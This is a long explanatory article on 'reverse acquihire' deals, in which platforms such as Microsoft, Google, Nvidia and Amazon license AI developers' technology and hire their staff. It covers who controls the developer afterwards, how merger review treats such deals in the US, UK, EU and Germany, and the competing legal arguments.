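# Control and decision rights when large platforms license an AI developer's models and hire its staff

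## What a licensing-plus-hiring deal is

In a licensing-plus-hiring deal, a large technology company pays to license an AI company's technology and hires its leading staff, but does not buy the company. Microsoft made this kind of deal widely known in March 2024, when it hired almost all the staff of Inflection AI, the maker of the chatbot Pi, and licensed its technology. Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia have since made similar deals, one of them for a reported $20 billion.

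A licensing-plus-hiring deal leaves two separate companies. The large company employs the people who built the models, while the AI company usually keeps the original rights to the models. In an ordinary acquisition, the buyer owns the company and can direct it, but observers disagree about who decides what to build, when to release it and how to guard against harm after a licensing-plus-hiring deal. Some hold that control effectively passes to the large company, and others that the AI company stays independent. A third view treats the arrangement as a distinct form between an alliance and an acquisition.

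The vocabulary is unsettled too. *The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026), a law review article, coins its term from "practically an acquisition" and lists several rivals, including "pseudo-acquisition" and "HALO" ("hire and license out"). Critics mostly say "reverse acquihire". The roles are the same under every name. The platform is the large technology company that takes the licence and hires the staff. The developer is the AI company as it was before the deal. It splits into a hired team, which moves to the platform, and a remaining company, which is the same legal entity with whatever staff, rights and cash it has left.

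### The parts of the deal

The fullest public record of such a deal is *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority. It describes job offers, a non-exclusive licence and three supporting agreements, with the prices blacked out. The later deals also include job offers and a licence, but their supporting terms vary and mostly remain secret.

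A company cannot sell its employees, so the platform has to offer them jobs, which they may decline or later leave. American and British courts do not order anyone to go on working for an employer they want to leave. The most a contract can usually do is limit where the person works next, through a non-compete clause, and California, where much of the industry is based, refuses to enforce nearly all such clauses. A developer can still threaten to sue a rival that recruits its staff in bulk, so the platform pays for the developer's consent and, in Microsoft's case, for a waiver of legal claims over the hiring. Apple described a recent deal with the data-automation company Ascend.io in a filing under an EU law that requires it to report certain acquisitions. The deal lets Apple "make employment offers to and hire certain employees" (quoted in Evans, 2026, *Apple acquires Sean Knapp’s Ascend.io*).

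A licence is permission to do what the owner of a technology could otherwise forbid, such as copying software, running a model or building products on it. The owner keeps any rights the licence does not grant. Under a non-exclusive licence, the owner may keep using the technology and license it to others, while an exclusive licence shuts others out, sometimes including the owner. The licence also sets which uses it covers, how long it lasts, and whether it includes later improvements. Microsoft's licence covered Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the date of the agreement.

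Some recent deals go further than a licence. Ascend.io also assigned certain patents to Apple, so Apple now owns them. In November 2026, Amazon announced that it would buy technology from Decart, which makes software that helps AI models run on different chips, and hire its founders and researchers. Amazon is not buying Decart's models, according to one unnamed person cited in *Amazon to Pay About $7.5 Billion For Decart AI Assets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit.

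The platform pays the licence fee to the developer company, whose board can then pass the money to shareholders through a dividend or share buyback. Poolside, a coding-AI developer that made a deal with Nvidia in August 2026, told its investors that it would distribute the whole $6 billion fee to them by the end of 2027. Character.AI, which makes chatbots that take on personas, used Google's money to buy out its investors and give its remaining employees cash and shares, according to *Reverse Acquihires in AI* (Haekens, 2026).

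Hutchinson argues that a platform that mainly wants the team still pays a licence fee to avoid lawsuits. Directors owe a duty of loyalty and care to their company and its shareholders, and a board that let the founders leave without getting anything in return could face a claim that it had failed in that duty. A fee lets the board present the transaction as a genuine sale of rights. This is an inference about motive, but the Inflection papers fit it, because the shareholders as well as the company agreed to waive their claims over the hiring.

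The last part is the company that carries on, with its own board and shareholders, though how much of it carries on varies widely. Ascend.io announced on its website that it was winding down. Rechsteiner (2026) reports in *Apple lizenziert Technologie von KI-Audio-Startup «Huxe»* that Huxe, an audio start-up, had closed its app in May, before its deal with Apple came to light in October 2026. Poolside kept all three of its founders and took $1 billion of new investment from Nvidia.

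### Shares, boards and the neighbouring kinds of deal

A company's owners hold shares, most of which carry votes. Shareholders elect the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and approves large decisions. Whoever holds most of the votes can therefore replace the board and, through it, the management. Investors in start-ups usually hold preferred shares, which carry extra rights. These rights commonly include a veto over a sale of the company and a liquidation preference, which entitles the investors to get their money back before other shareholders receive anything.

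In a full acquisition, the buyer takes all the shares, or enough to control the board, and the company's staff, contracts and debts come with it. The chip maker AMD's agreement in September 2026 to buy the AI company World Labs for $8.2 billion is an example. In an acquihire, the buyer also purchases the company, but mainly for its engineers. Louis Lehot, a partner at the law firm Foley & Lardner, describes the old pattern as buying a start-up for its staff and shelving the product. All shareholders are paid for their shares, including those who are not engineers.

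A licensing-plus-hiring deal transfers at most a minority of the developer's shares, and often none, so the shareholders' usual protections may not apply. Hutchinson points out that the standard veto covers a sale and that this transaction is not formally a sale, so she suggests that investors write new clauses to cover it. The platform pays the hired team, while investors and the staff left behind share the licence fee, which Hutchinson says is generally far less than they would get in a purchase.

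In a minority investment, by contrast, the investor takes shares and perhaps a board seat, but the staff stay at the developer. Some deals combine elements of both forms. Meta paid $14.3 billion in June 2025 for 49% of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and hired its chief executive. Nvidia both invested in Poolside and licensed its software.

### The main deals

Most of the sums in the table below come from press reports. The regulator blacked out the Inflection prices. The Poolside terms come from an unpublished letter to investors that the news site Newcomer obtained, according to TNW's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory*. The figure for Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, appears in a letter to Nvidia from two US senators, Warren and Blumenthal (2026). Nvidia called that deal simply a non-exclusive licensing agreement in the highlights of its quarterly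 results.

Other details come from four press reports. The Korean journalist 이's *회사 안 사고 핵심팀만 쏙… 빅테크서 확산하는 ‘인재 인수’* covers the break-up of Windsurf, a coding-tool company. CNA's *Amazon to buy Decart's AI chip optimization tech*, a Reuters story, covers Decart and Scale AI. The other two reports cover Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) describes Google's talks with the company, and 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) reports that Google completed the hiring. A dash means that none of these sources gives the detail.

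| Deal | Date | Reported sum | Staff moved | What remained | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Inflection | March 2024 | $620m for the licence, $30m for the waiver | Almost all, including two of three founders | Two employees; the company now mainly licenses its technology | CMA; Haekens |
| Amazon–Adept | June 2024 | $25m licence fee, or at least $330m in total | Co-founders and two-thirds of staff | Four people by August 2025 | Haekens |
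| Google–Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7bn | Both founders and 30 of 130 staff | A staff-owned company that no longer trains its own models | Haekens |
| Meta–Scale AI (variant: 49% stake) | June 2025 | $14.3bn | Chief executive and a few top researchers | A working company, which cut 200 jobs in July 2025 | CNA; Haekens |
| Google–Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4bn | Chief executive, a co-founder and core researchers | About 250 staff, the product and its customers, which the start-up Cognition agreed to buy three days later | 이; Haekens |
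| Nvidia–Groq (variant: chips, not models) | December 2025 | $20bn | Chief executive, president and many key staff | A company worth $3.5bn in an August 2026 funding round | Warren and Blumenthal; TNW |
| Google DeepMind–Contextual AI | May 2026 | — | — | — | — |
| Nvidia–Poolside | August 2026 | $6bn for the licence, plus a $1bn investment | Offers to 109 people | Three founders, with plans not yet public | TNW |
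| Google–Mechanize | August–September 2026 | About $1.5bn under discussion | At least one co-founder | — | SiliconANGLE; 新浪网 |
| Apple–Huxe | Public in October 2026 | — | Offers to certain staff | App already closed | Rechsteiner |
| Apple–Ascend.io | Public in October 2026 | — | Offers to certain staff | A company winding down | Evans |
| Amazon–Decart (variant: technology bought) | November 2026 | About $7.5bn | Founders, researchers and engineers | The company's AI models | CNA; NDTV Profit |

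The sums are poor measures of what a licence is worth. Some also cover pay for the hired team or a waiver, and Meta's payment bought shares. The two Adept figures differ by a factor of thirteen, probably because the smaller covers only the licence fee and the larger, from the *New York Times*, covers everything Amazon would pay. Accounts also conflict on whether Google invested in Character.AI, which matters more for control. Hutchinson writes that Google invested directly in the company on top of the licence, whereas 이 reports that Google took no stake and that Google says it holds none.

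### What merger review looks at

In merger review, a competition authority examines a combination of businesses and may block it or attach conditions. The authority must first establish that the law lets it examine the transaction, which is harder when the deal doesn't involve a purchase. The tests for this differ by jurisdiction.

In the United States, the Hart–Scott–Rodino Act requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice before completing a large acquisition of voting shares or assets. The companies must then wait, normally for 30 days, while the agencies decide whether to investigate further. Hiring people is not an acquisition of shares or assets, and a non-exclusive licence generally does not count as one. The agencies can still investigate a deal that needed no filing. A federal rule also requires them to disregard any device adopted to avoid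 filing and to judge the substance of the deal.

British merger law applies when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct and the businesses are large enough in turnover or share of supply. The CMA interprets "enterprise" as all or part of a business's activities, so it need not be a company. In the Inflection case, the CMA said that a team with relevant know-how may qualify even without other assets. It found that it could review the deal, then cleared it because Inflection had put little competitive pressure on its rivals.

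The lowest degree of control that British law recognises is material influence, the ability to affect another company's policy in a way that matters. The Macfarlanes law firm briefing *Competition law at a technological inflection point* notes that the CMA has reviewed a stake as small as the 16% Amazon took in the delivery company Deliveroo. Microsoft's position in the French developer Mistral did not amount to material influence because it involved a prospective holding under 1%, no board seat, and non-exclusive terms for computing and distribution.

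The European Union's merger regulation covers a lasting change of control over all or part of a business, whether by purchase, "by contract or by any other means". Haekens explains that if the buyer takes only assets, they must amount to a business with its own market presence and turnover. A research team with no sales of its own may not easily fit that description.

### The reasons offered for the form

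Speed comes up in nearly every account. A purchase large enough to require a filing also requires a merger agreement, and the parties negotiate at length over who bears the risk that a regulator objects. Hutchinson gives the example of Penguin Random House, which agreed to buy Simon & Schuster in 2020, lost in court nearly two years later and owed a $200 million break-up fee. Haekens says the licensing-plus-hiring deals took weeks. 이 refers instead to how soon work can begin, since a team that has already built a product together can start at once, while a platform that recruits researchers one by one must first turn them into a team.

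That argument assumes that few people have trained a leading model. The groups that do it can be small. Poolside's chief executive, Eiso Kant, said that fewer than 70 people built the company's model. Haekens cites research that companies more often buy a whole firm when non-compete clauses make its staff hard to poach, which may help explain why licensing-plus-hiring deals took hold in California.

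Developers often make these deals because of the cost of computing. Poolside wrote in its letter that it had six weeks to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 Nvidia chips and lost the cluster when it missed the deadline. It also wrote that it could have built a competitive model with 10,000 to 20,000 chips, but that the next year's leading models would need clusters more than ten times larger. A company in that position can sell what it has already built and return money to investors who might otherwise lose it.

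A platform may also not want the rest of the company. Microsoft told the CMA that buying Inflection outright made no sense because it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and had no use for Inflection's chatbot, users or trademark. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported this "to an extent" but also showed other motives, which the CMA redacted.

Companies may also use these deals to avoid merger review. Haekens cites a *New York Times* report in which people involved in the deals described a wish to sidestep regulators, and she thinks this mattered more than saving time, while 이 puts speed first. The two motives are hard to separate because much of the time saved is time a review would have taken.

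### The decisions an AI developer takes

Control of a developer after such a deal consists of decision rights, which are powers to settle particular questions. The first is the right to set research direction, meaning which abilities to pursue and for which products. Google, for instance, set the Windsurf researchers to work on coding agents for its Gemini models. The next is the right to decide how much computing power to buy or rent and which projects get it, since a project cannot continue without chips. Training decisions determine what data a model learns from, what behaviour the process rewards, and when a training run starts and stops.

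Release decisions cover whether a finished model goes out, when, to whom and in what form. A company can keep the model on its own servers and let customers send it requests, or publish the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download. Safeguards include the tests a model must pass before release, the requests it refuses and the limits on who may use it. Monitoring begins once people use the model and involves watching for misuse, investigating incidents and telling outsiders about them.

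Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model, retrain it and, in doing so, remove its safeguards. If the platform receives the weights under the licence, both companies hold the same model, and each makes its own decisions about release and safeguards unless the contract provides otherwise. The last decision is whether to withdraw a model. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, as Huxe did with its app. It cannot recall published weights, such as those of a model Poolside released openly before its deal, and it can withdraw a licensee's copy only if the licence allows it.

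A company can hold these rights without the means to use them. No reported term of the Google deal forbids Character.AI from training its own models; the company stopped doing so because it does not have the capital.

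## The case that control passes to the platform

The case that control passes to the platform rests on what makes an AI developer valuable. Such a company owns few buildings or machines, and it often rents its chips. Most of its worth lies in its existing models and in the small group of people who know how to train a leading model. After a licensing-plus-hiring deal, the platform employs those people and can tell them what to build next. The licence also lets it use the models they have already built, so buying the whole company would add little.

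The remaining company keeps the right to license its technology to others, but that right may soon lose most of its value. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) quotes a March 2026 letter on Nvidia's deal with Groq, in which Senators Warren and Blumenthal wrote that the licence was non-exclusive but would be worth less to other companies because Groq would innovate more slowly without its key employees. Leading AI models go out of date within months, and the platform employs the team that would build their successors, so even a non-exclusive licence can end up useful mainly to the platform.

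Nvidia's accounts support this view of where the value lay. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*, Nvidia recorded $16.9 billion for the deal and assigned only $2.5 billion of that to the technology. It booked the other $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of a purchase price that a buyer cannot assign to identifiable assets, and attributed it mainly to the workforce and the future development of the technology. US accounting rules allow a company to record goodwill only when it acquires a business rather than separate assets. Nvidia therefore appears to have accounted for the deal as the purchase of a business, although it bought no shares in Groq.

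The engineers in that article allege in a lawsuit that Groq's former board and chief executive kept billions from other shareholders. They put the licence fee at $17 billion and a separate pool of Nvidia stock for engineers moving to Nvidia at $3 billion, which would explain why reports of the price differ. Groq calls the suit meritless.

If the platform wants the start-up's team rather than its technology, the licence fee looks like a purchase price for the company. Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein (2025), in *No Exit*, describe the fee as really a way to pay off the start-up's venture investors. Hutchinson notes that Google's AI staff told the *Wall Street Journal* they did not know what Google would do with the technology it had licensed from Character.AI.

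Writers who accept this account draw different conclusions from it. Hutchinson argues that legal control of a company and control of its business used to go together so closely that merger law could treat them as one, and that these deals separate them. Yet she suggests contractual remedies, such as letting investors demand an auction of the company whenever a platform proposes such a deal, or take a share of the founders' future earnings. Haekens, who is more concerned with competition, thinks the platform takes most of the company's value and removes a rival, though she accepts that it does not become the owner. Two recent comments in American law journals go further and argue that existing merger law covers these deals.

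### People as assets

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main American merger statute, prohibits a company from acquiring another's shares or assets if the acquisition may substantially lessen competition. It applies even if the companies did not have to report the deal. David Wong argues in *An Acquisition by Another Name*, a comment in the *Yale Law Journal*, that human capital can be one of those assets.

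In National Law Review's *How AI talent deals are testing Clayton Act Section 7*, Wong focuses on what a deal transfers economically, regardless of who owns the company afterwards. In the Windsurf deal, Google acquired no shares but hired the company's leaders and several researchers. If their skills count as an asset, a court could consider whether acquiring them harmed competition, as it would for a factory or a patent. Otherwise, Wong warns, platforms will increasingly use such deals to gain critical capabilities without a merger.

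One objection is that employees remain free to leave, and competition between employers normally raises their pay. An article in ProMarket partly answers this objection. Antitrust lawyers usually treat hiring as buying an input from a supplier, which is harmless in most cases, but a company that hires a rival's whole team may in effect have absorbed the rival. On this view, the size and role of the group matter more than the hiring itself.

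Section 7 also concerns future harm, which makes it suited to deals involving start-ups with small sales and large prospects. An article published by NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, notes that such a company's importance may lie in what it could become. Cornerstone Research's *Acquihires and Labor Markets* reports that Quillian, a former FTC official, thought the agencies' guidelines on removing potential entrants, restricting key inputs and entrenching dominance could apply, though he expected section 7 itself to be challenging to use. Courts have not yet decided the point.

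### The argument for requiring a filing

In the second comment, *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* (*University of Chicago Law Review*, 2026), Fridman argues that the agencies could require filings under the Hart–Scott–Rodino Act before these deals close, without waiting for Congress. They would treat the deals as acquisitions of a developer's business information and know-how.

Fridman writes that regulators usually count tangible things such as land and machinery when they measure an acquisition, although the intangible assets companies acquired in 2019 were worth nearly eight times as much as the tangible ones. But regulators already count some licences as acquisitions. A 2013 FTC rule treats a transfer of pharmaceutical patent rights as an acquisition of assets, even if the owner keeps a limited right to manufacture for the licensee. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in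 2015.

Fridman stretches the precedent by inferring that a transfer need not be exclusive to count. A drug company that can manufacture only for its licensee has given up the market, whereas Groq can still license its designs to anyone. She acknowledges that the court also relied on deference to agencies, a doctrine the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024.

Guidance that the FTC and the Justice Department issued in 2017 comes closer. The agencies said they would apply merger analysis to a licence that is non-exclusive in name but "exclusive in fact". An enforcer could argue that Inflection's change of business left Microsoft as the only real user of its technology. Fridman expects a win on that argument would not last, because the parties to the next deal could relabel the payments. Microsoft, for example, could have paid less for its licence and more for the waiver of legal claims.

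She therefore turns to divestiture orders. When a merger would harm competition, the agencies may make the companies sell part of the business to a buyer that can compete in their place. The orders list what the companies must sell, including intangibles. A 2019 FTC order involving the food distributor US Foods covered "business information", which it defined to include the "unwritten knowledge of employees". Orders involving Bayer and Anheuser-Busch listed know-how. Fridman reasons that if one company can sell such knowledge, another can acquire it.

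Unlike Wong, Fridman does not claim that a transfer of employees is itself an acquisition of assets, and she notes that no divestiture order has defined staff as assets. In her account, the employees carry know-how from one company to the other. A platform that recruits a few engineers and pays their employer nothing would not have to make a filing, but a huge payment to that employer suggests something more than recruitment.

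She compares the payment with ordinary licence fees to show that it cannot be for the licence alone. AI data licences since 2020 have cost between $500,000 and $50 million a year, and the largest upfront fee for a biopharmaceutical licence as of 2018 was $240 million. Neither is a close match for a licence to a developer's models, and she calls the data figures only a rough benchmark. Not all the deals exceed the ordinary range, since the licence fee that Haekens gives for Adept is $25 million.

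Fridman also relies on the federal rule against devices for avoiding a filing. Her main example is a 2019 case in which the government accused Canon and Toshiba of disguising the sale of a Toshiba subsidiary. Toshiba sold all the subsidiary's voting shares for $900 to a third party that held the company temporarily, while Canon paid $6 billion for a single non-voting share. The two companies settled for $5 million. Unlike Canon, which was in the process of acquiring the subsidiary, Nvidia has no reported plan to own Groq. To find that Nvidia had disguised an acquisition of assets, a court would first have to accept that know-how is an asset.

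A 1960 federal court ruling in a case against Columbia Pictures gives her some support on that point. It held that "acquire" and "assets" are imprecise terms that cover a broad range of transactions. Her appeal to history is weaker. The Clayton Act of 1914 covered only purchases of shares, and companies avoided it by buying assets until Congress changed the law in 1950. Congress added the filing requirement in 1976. Lawmakers evidently disliked these gaps, but they closed them by passing new statutes, so this history offers little precedent for an agency that wants to reinterpret an old statute.

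Fridman suggests that three factors should decide which deals the parties must report:

- **Money.** The agencies would add up everything the platform pays, whatever the label, perhaps with a higher threshold than for ordinary purchases.
- **Staff.** They would look at the share of employees who moved, how important those people were, and whether enough know-how stayed behind for the company to compete.
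- **Later changes.** They would check whether the platform took over the developer's former work while the developer closed or changed course.

Microsoft's deal with Inflection meets all three. Character.AI is harder to place. Google paid billions but hired fewer than a quarter of the staff. Character.AI kept its chatbots, but it lost both founders and no longer trains its own models. Fridman advises against a minimum percentage of staff, because a platform that pays billions for a handful of people presumably thinks they are worth it. Having no minimum makes the test harder to evade, but companies then have more trouble knowing in advance whether they must file, and they can be fined if they get it wrong. She leaves the full definition of know-how to later work. She also points out that even if the agencies had reviewed these deals, they might have approved every one.

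### What American enforcers have done

The FTC opened inquiries into the Inflection and Adept deals in 2024. Hutchinson writes that both inquiries appear to have stalled after the change of administration, and Fridman identified no public findings from the Inflection inquiry as of May 2026.

Interest revived in January 2026, when the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said in an interview that the agency was "beginning to look very closely at how these things work". According to Mondaq's *AI Acquihires Under Fire*, he said that no single rule determines when a hiring deal becomes a reportable acquisition, and that the FTC might need to issue guidance. Warren, Blumenthal and Senator Ron Wyden urged the FTC and the Justice Department to scrutinise the deals, which they said "function as de facto mergers".

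On March 19 a senior FTC staff member said the deals clearly amount to acquisitions of assets (Koenig 2026, *FTC Official Says 'Reverse Acquihires' Come With 'Risk'*). A week later the FTC's top antitrust official said they appear designed solely to avoid the reporting rules (Koenig 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, called them a potential "red flag". The International Center for Law & Economics considers such suspicion misplaced (*Acquihires and Antitrust*).

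These statements are hard to reconcile with the FTC's practice. HSF Kramer notes that the agency's filing office has long treated hiring and non-exclusive licences, however costly, as outside the reporting rules. Nvidia and Groq went ahead without a filing on that basis. An enforcer would struggle to penalise companies for following the agency's known position.

No guidance appears to have replaced it. Mogin Law's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers*, from November 2026, mentions none and describes companies as still testing such arrangements. The agencies have been occupied with a different dispute since a judge struck down the FTC's expanded filing form earlier in the year. The government's appeal is on hold until December 31. That case concerns how much information a filing must contain, so it will not settle which deals require a filing.

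The Justice Department's inquiry into Nvidia and Groq has gone furthest. The *New York Times* revealed it on September 9, 2026, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports*. The department is investigating whether Nvidia tried to avoid antitrust scrutiny. It opened the inquiry shortly after the companies announced the deal in December 2025 and has sent Nvidia a formal demand for information, according to two unnamed people cited in The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia’s licensing deal with Groq*. They said the department might find no wrongdoing, or might fine Nvidia but would probably not require it to undo the deal. Nvidia replied that the deal shows the American system promoting innovation and rewarding entrepreneurs.

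The engineers' lawsuit had no known outcome when Tom's Hardware covered it in October. Later that month, NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reported that a broader, years-long investigation of Nvidia was also continuing and included questions about its acquisitions, investments and sales practices.

A fine would leave the engineers at Nvidia and the licence in force. The largest penalty so far for failing to file is $12 million, less than a thousandth of the Groq licence fee. The medical-device companies Edwards Lifesciences and Genesis MedTech agreed to pay it in November 2026 while denying that they broke the law. Edwards had bought a Genesis company for just under the filing threshold and promised to invest $25 million in Genesis. The government alleged that the investment was partly payment for the company, which lends some support to Fridman's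 case for counting a licence fee as part of the price of a team.

### The position in the EU and Germany

European authorities have been more willing to call such a deal a merger, though they have ruled on only one. In September 2024 the European Commission said that Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection was a "concentration", the EU's term for a deal that its merger law covers. Fridman quotes the Commission's two reasons: Microsoft had obtained everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in AI models and chatbots, and Inflection was moving to a different activity. The Commission never assessed the effect on competition, because the seven member states that had asked for a review withdrew their requests.

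Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, reached a similar view that November. It said that hiring all the employees, together with the financing and intellectual property agreements, was a merger, and described the result as a de facto takeover. It did not pursue the case because Inflection had no substantial operations in Germany.

Fridman counts three authorities, including the British regulator, that share her intuition. But all three looked at the same deal, in which nearly every employee moved and the company changed its business, so they would not necessarily reach the same conclusion about Character.AI or Poolside. Haekens adds that neither the Commission nor the German authority explained whether the hiring would have been enough without the licence.

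Haekens sees turnover thresholds as the main obstacle in Europe. A start-up with a valuable team and few sales usually falls below them. Germany and Austria therefore also count the value of a transaction, while Spain and Portugal use market shares and Italy can call in some smaller deals. Germany's test still did not cover Inflection, because it also requires substantial business in the country, which Inflection lacked. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that the Commission overhauled its merger guidelines in 2026. Such guidelines explain how the Commission assesses a merger, whereas the thresholds are in the merger regulation.

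Authorities can also challenge a deal after it closes. In the *Towercast* judgment of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice allowed national authorities to do this when a company that already dominates a market buys another in a deal too small for prior review. The authority must show that the deal leaves only companies whose behaviour depends on the dominant one. Haekens doubts that anyone could show this in AI, where the largest platforms still compete with each other. She also sees a problem with finding a remedy. Although an authority can order a company to sell a factory, it could hardly order engineers to return to their old employer.

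### From assets to control of the company

Wong and Fridman argue that a platform acquires assets when it hires a team and pays the company the team leaves. Even if they are right, this does not show that the platform controls that company. Section 7 covers buying assets from a seller that still runs its own affairs, so neither Wong nor Fridman has to prove that the platform can direct the company.

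Divestiture orders, Fridman's best evidence, show how know-how can be transferred without giving the buyer any power over the seller. A company that sells know-how under such an order keeps control of itself, and the agencies want the buyer to compete against it.

The European test comes closer, because a concentration requires a change of control, but that control can be over all or part of a business. The Commission's reasons concerned Inflection's position in AI models and chatbots, and the Commission expected Inflection to continue with other work. Microsoft could therefore take over an activity without gaining power to direct Inflection.

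Microsoft employs the former Inflection researchers, so it can set their next project. But a non-exclusive licence does not let it stop Inflection from licensing its models to a rival, replace Inflection's management or shut the company down, as an owner could. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* makes a similar point about Nvidia. Antitrust law generally focuses on whether control has changed hands, and a non-exclusive licence does not transfer control.

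Other contract terms might give the platform control. *Control Capture and Competition* (2026) argues that antitrust review should extend to control that a company gains through contracts such as exclusive dealing, even if it buys no shares. For example, the remaining company might promise not to serve the platform's rivals. No such promise has become public in the main deals, but most of the contracts are secret, so the lack of press reports is weak evidence that none exists.

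Groq has lost a great deal since its deal with Nvidia, though it remains legally separate. It has dropped chip design and moved entirely to cloud computing, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Tom's Hardware. Its valuation in August 2026 was about half what it had been before the deal. Yet it has raised new money, says it runs 13 data centres and plans a large expansion in 2027. No account shows Nvidia dictating those choices, but Groq is installing Nvidia systems based on the technology it licensed to Nvidia, and Nvidia planned to invest in its August funding round. Any influence this gives Nvidia over Groq would come from being a supplier and investor, not from the licence or the hiring.

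## The case that the developer stays independent

The first argument that the developer stays independent is that the platform usually can't outvote its management. In most deals that combine licensing and hiring, the platform gets no votes and no board seat, and when it does take shares, it takes a minority stake. The directors still answer to the developer's shareholders, and a non-exclusive licence lets the developer sell the same technology to the platform's competitors. "We haven't acquired Groq," an Nvidia spokesperson said of the company's deal with Groq, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Pays $6 Billion to License Poolside AI Model-Development Software*.

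On this view, the staff who move have taken better jobs. According to ProMarket, the industry argues that the deals are ordinary competition for workers in a market that increasingly values people over products, and that a developer that wanted to keep its staff could have offered them more.

Some defenders of these deals acknowledge that they weaken the developer. American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*, a think tank paper arguing against heavy regulation of the deals, accepts that the start-up carries on "albeit in a much more limited capacity". The law firm Torys (2026) more bluntly calls the companies left behind "often hollowed-out". A company can shrink to a handful of people and still be legally independent, because that status depends on who has the right to make its decisions.

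### Why hiring may not count as an acquisition

Wong treats a team's skills as an asset that a platform can acquire. The International Center for Law & Economics took the opposite position on its blog, Truth on the Market, in April 2026. It argues that American antitrust law targets conduct that meaningfully affects competition, and that these deals rarely do. The Center considers the effect of moving talent too short-lived for section 7 of the Clayton Act. It finds the possible harm too speculative for section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It regards the resulting gap in enforcement as intended.

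The argument relies on workers being able to leave, unlike other assets, such as factories, which stay with their buyer. An engineer who joins Microsoft in March can leave for a competitor in September. Competition on the Merits' *Do Reverse Acquihires Really Evade Antitrust Review?* adds that such a deal usually resembles an employment contract with the team more than an acquisition.

Some evidence suggests that people do leave. In *Acquihires in the Technology Sector*, Caminade, Kirk Fair and colleagues (2025) reviewed the economic research and found several studies in which employees who arrived through an acquisition left at much higher rates than other workers. In one, Ng and Stuart found that the most senior and best-educated technology employees were the most likely to leave. In another, Ederer, Seibel and Simcoe found that such departures spread innovation to other firms. Caminade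 and her co-authors, who work for an economics consultancy, infer that a platform may not keep concentrated expertise for long.

That inference is uncertain for licensing-plus-hiring deals. Ng and Stuart compared acquired employees with ordinary hires, and a team hired in such a deal resembles both groups. Its members move together, like acquired employees, but each has accepted an offer, like ordinary hires, and that offer may have been designed to make them stay. Their turnover could therefore be lower than that of acquired employees.

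The argument also covers only the hired staff. Truth on the Market's *Acquihires and Other Antitrust Ghost Stories* distinguishes pure acquihires from "license-and-hire" agreements, in which the platform also gets technology. Nvidia would still have its licence if every former Poolside engineer left.

Staff who leave the platform also do not restore the developer unless they rejoin it. A researcher who leaves Microsoft, for example, weakens Microsoft's hold on the former Inflection team but does not help Inflection by leaving.

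### California's ban on non-compete clauses

Employees' freedom to leave depends partly on where they work. Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that stops a person from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. The rule dates from 1872, and in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008) the state's supreme court refused to make an exception for narrow restrictions. Since January 2024, another statute has declared such clauses void regardless of where and when the parties signed them. Employers can still protect trade secrets, so an engineer may take skills to a competitor but not confidential code or documents.

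A Californian developer therefore cannot use a non-compete clause to keep its researchers from joining a platform. The platform could recruit them one at a time and pay the developer nothing. On this view, a licence fee compensates the developer for a loss it could not have prevented. But Microsoft paid for a waiver, which suggests that it saw some legal risk in recruiting a whole team.

The platform cannot use a non-compete clause to hold the team either. Californian law makes an exception for someone who sells a company, or all of their shares in one, and lets them promise the buyer not to compete with it. A platform could therefore bind the founders after an ordinary acquisition, but probably not after a licensing-and-hiring deal, because the founders have not sold it their company. To use the exception, the platform would have to argue that it had bought the business, which would contradict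 what it tells competition authorities.

Pay can have much the same effect as a non-compete clause, because an engineer who would forfeit millions of dollars in unvested shares by resigning has a strong reason to stay. Caminade and colleagues report that policymakers disagree about how much retention agreements and non-compete clauses limit staff movement. Portugal's competition authority found non-compete clauses in some AI developers' contracts, while the European Commission found that they were not widespread. Poolside also operates in Paris, and French courts enforce such clauses if they are limited in scope and the employer compensates the employee.

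Some critics of the deals accept that competition benefits when workers can change jobs easily. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, wants to look closely at the deals, but the law firm Proskauer quotes him as saying that non-compete agreements raise barriers for potential rivals. His fellow commissioner Mark Meador fears that platforms hire talent to keep it from competitors. American Action Forum replies that the agencies would first have to examine what restrictions the new employees face, because it is hard to hoard people who can easily resign.

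### What restrictions might cost founders and workers

The think tank mainly argues that restricting licensing-plus-hiring deals as well as acquisitions could discourage people from founding or funding start-ups. Founders and venture investors rely heavily on selling to larger firms, and these deals give them another way to get paid if regulators make such sales harder. Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein share the worry about investment, although, like some other writers, they see the licence fee as a way of paying off investors. Caminade and colleagues extend the argument to employees, who may be less willing to join a start-up if it no longer offers a path to a large company. They note that there has been little research on this.

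American Action Forum blames the Biden administration's merger policy for the rise of the deals. It cites a 2025 paper which found that the agencies challenged five acquisitions of start-ups between 2011 and 2019 (2% of all their challenges) and 14 between 2020 and 2023 (15.2%). The second period begins a year before Biden took office.

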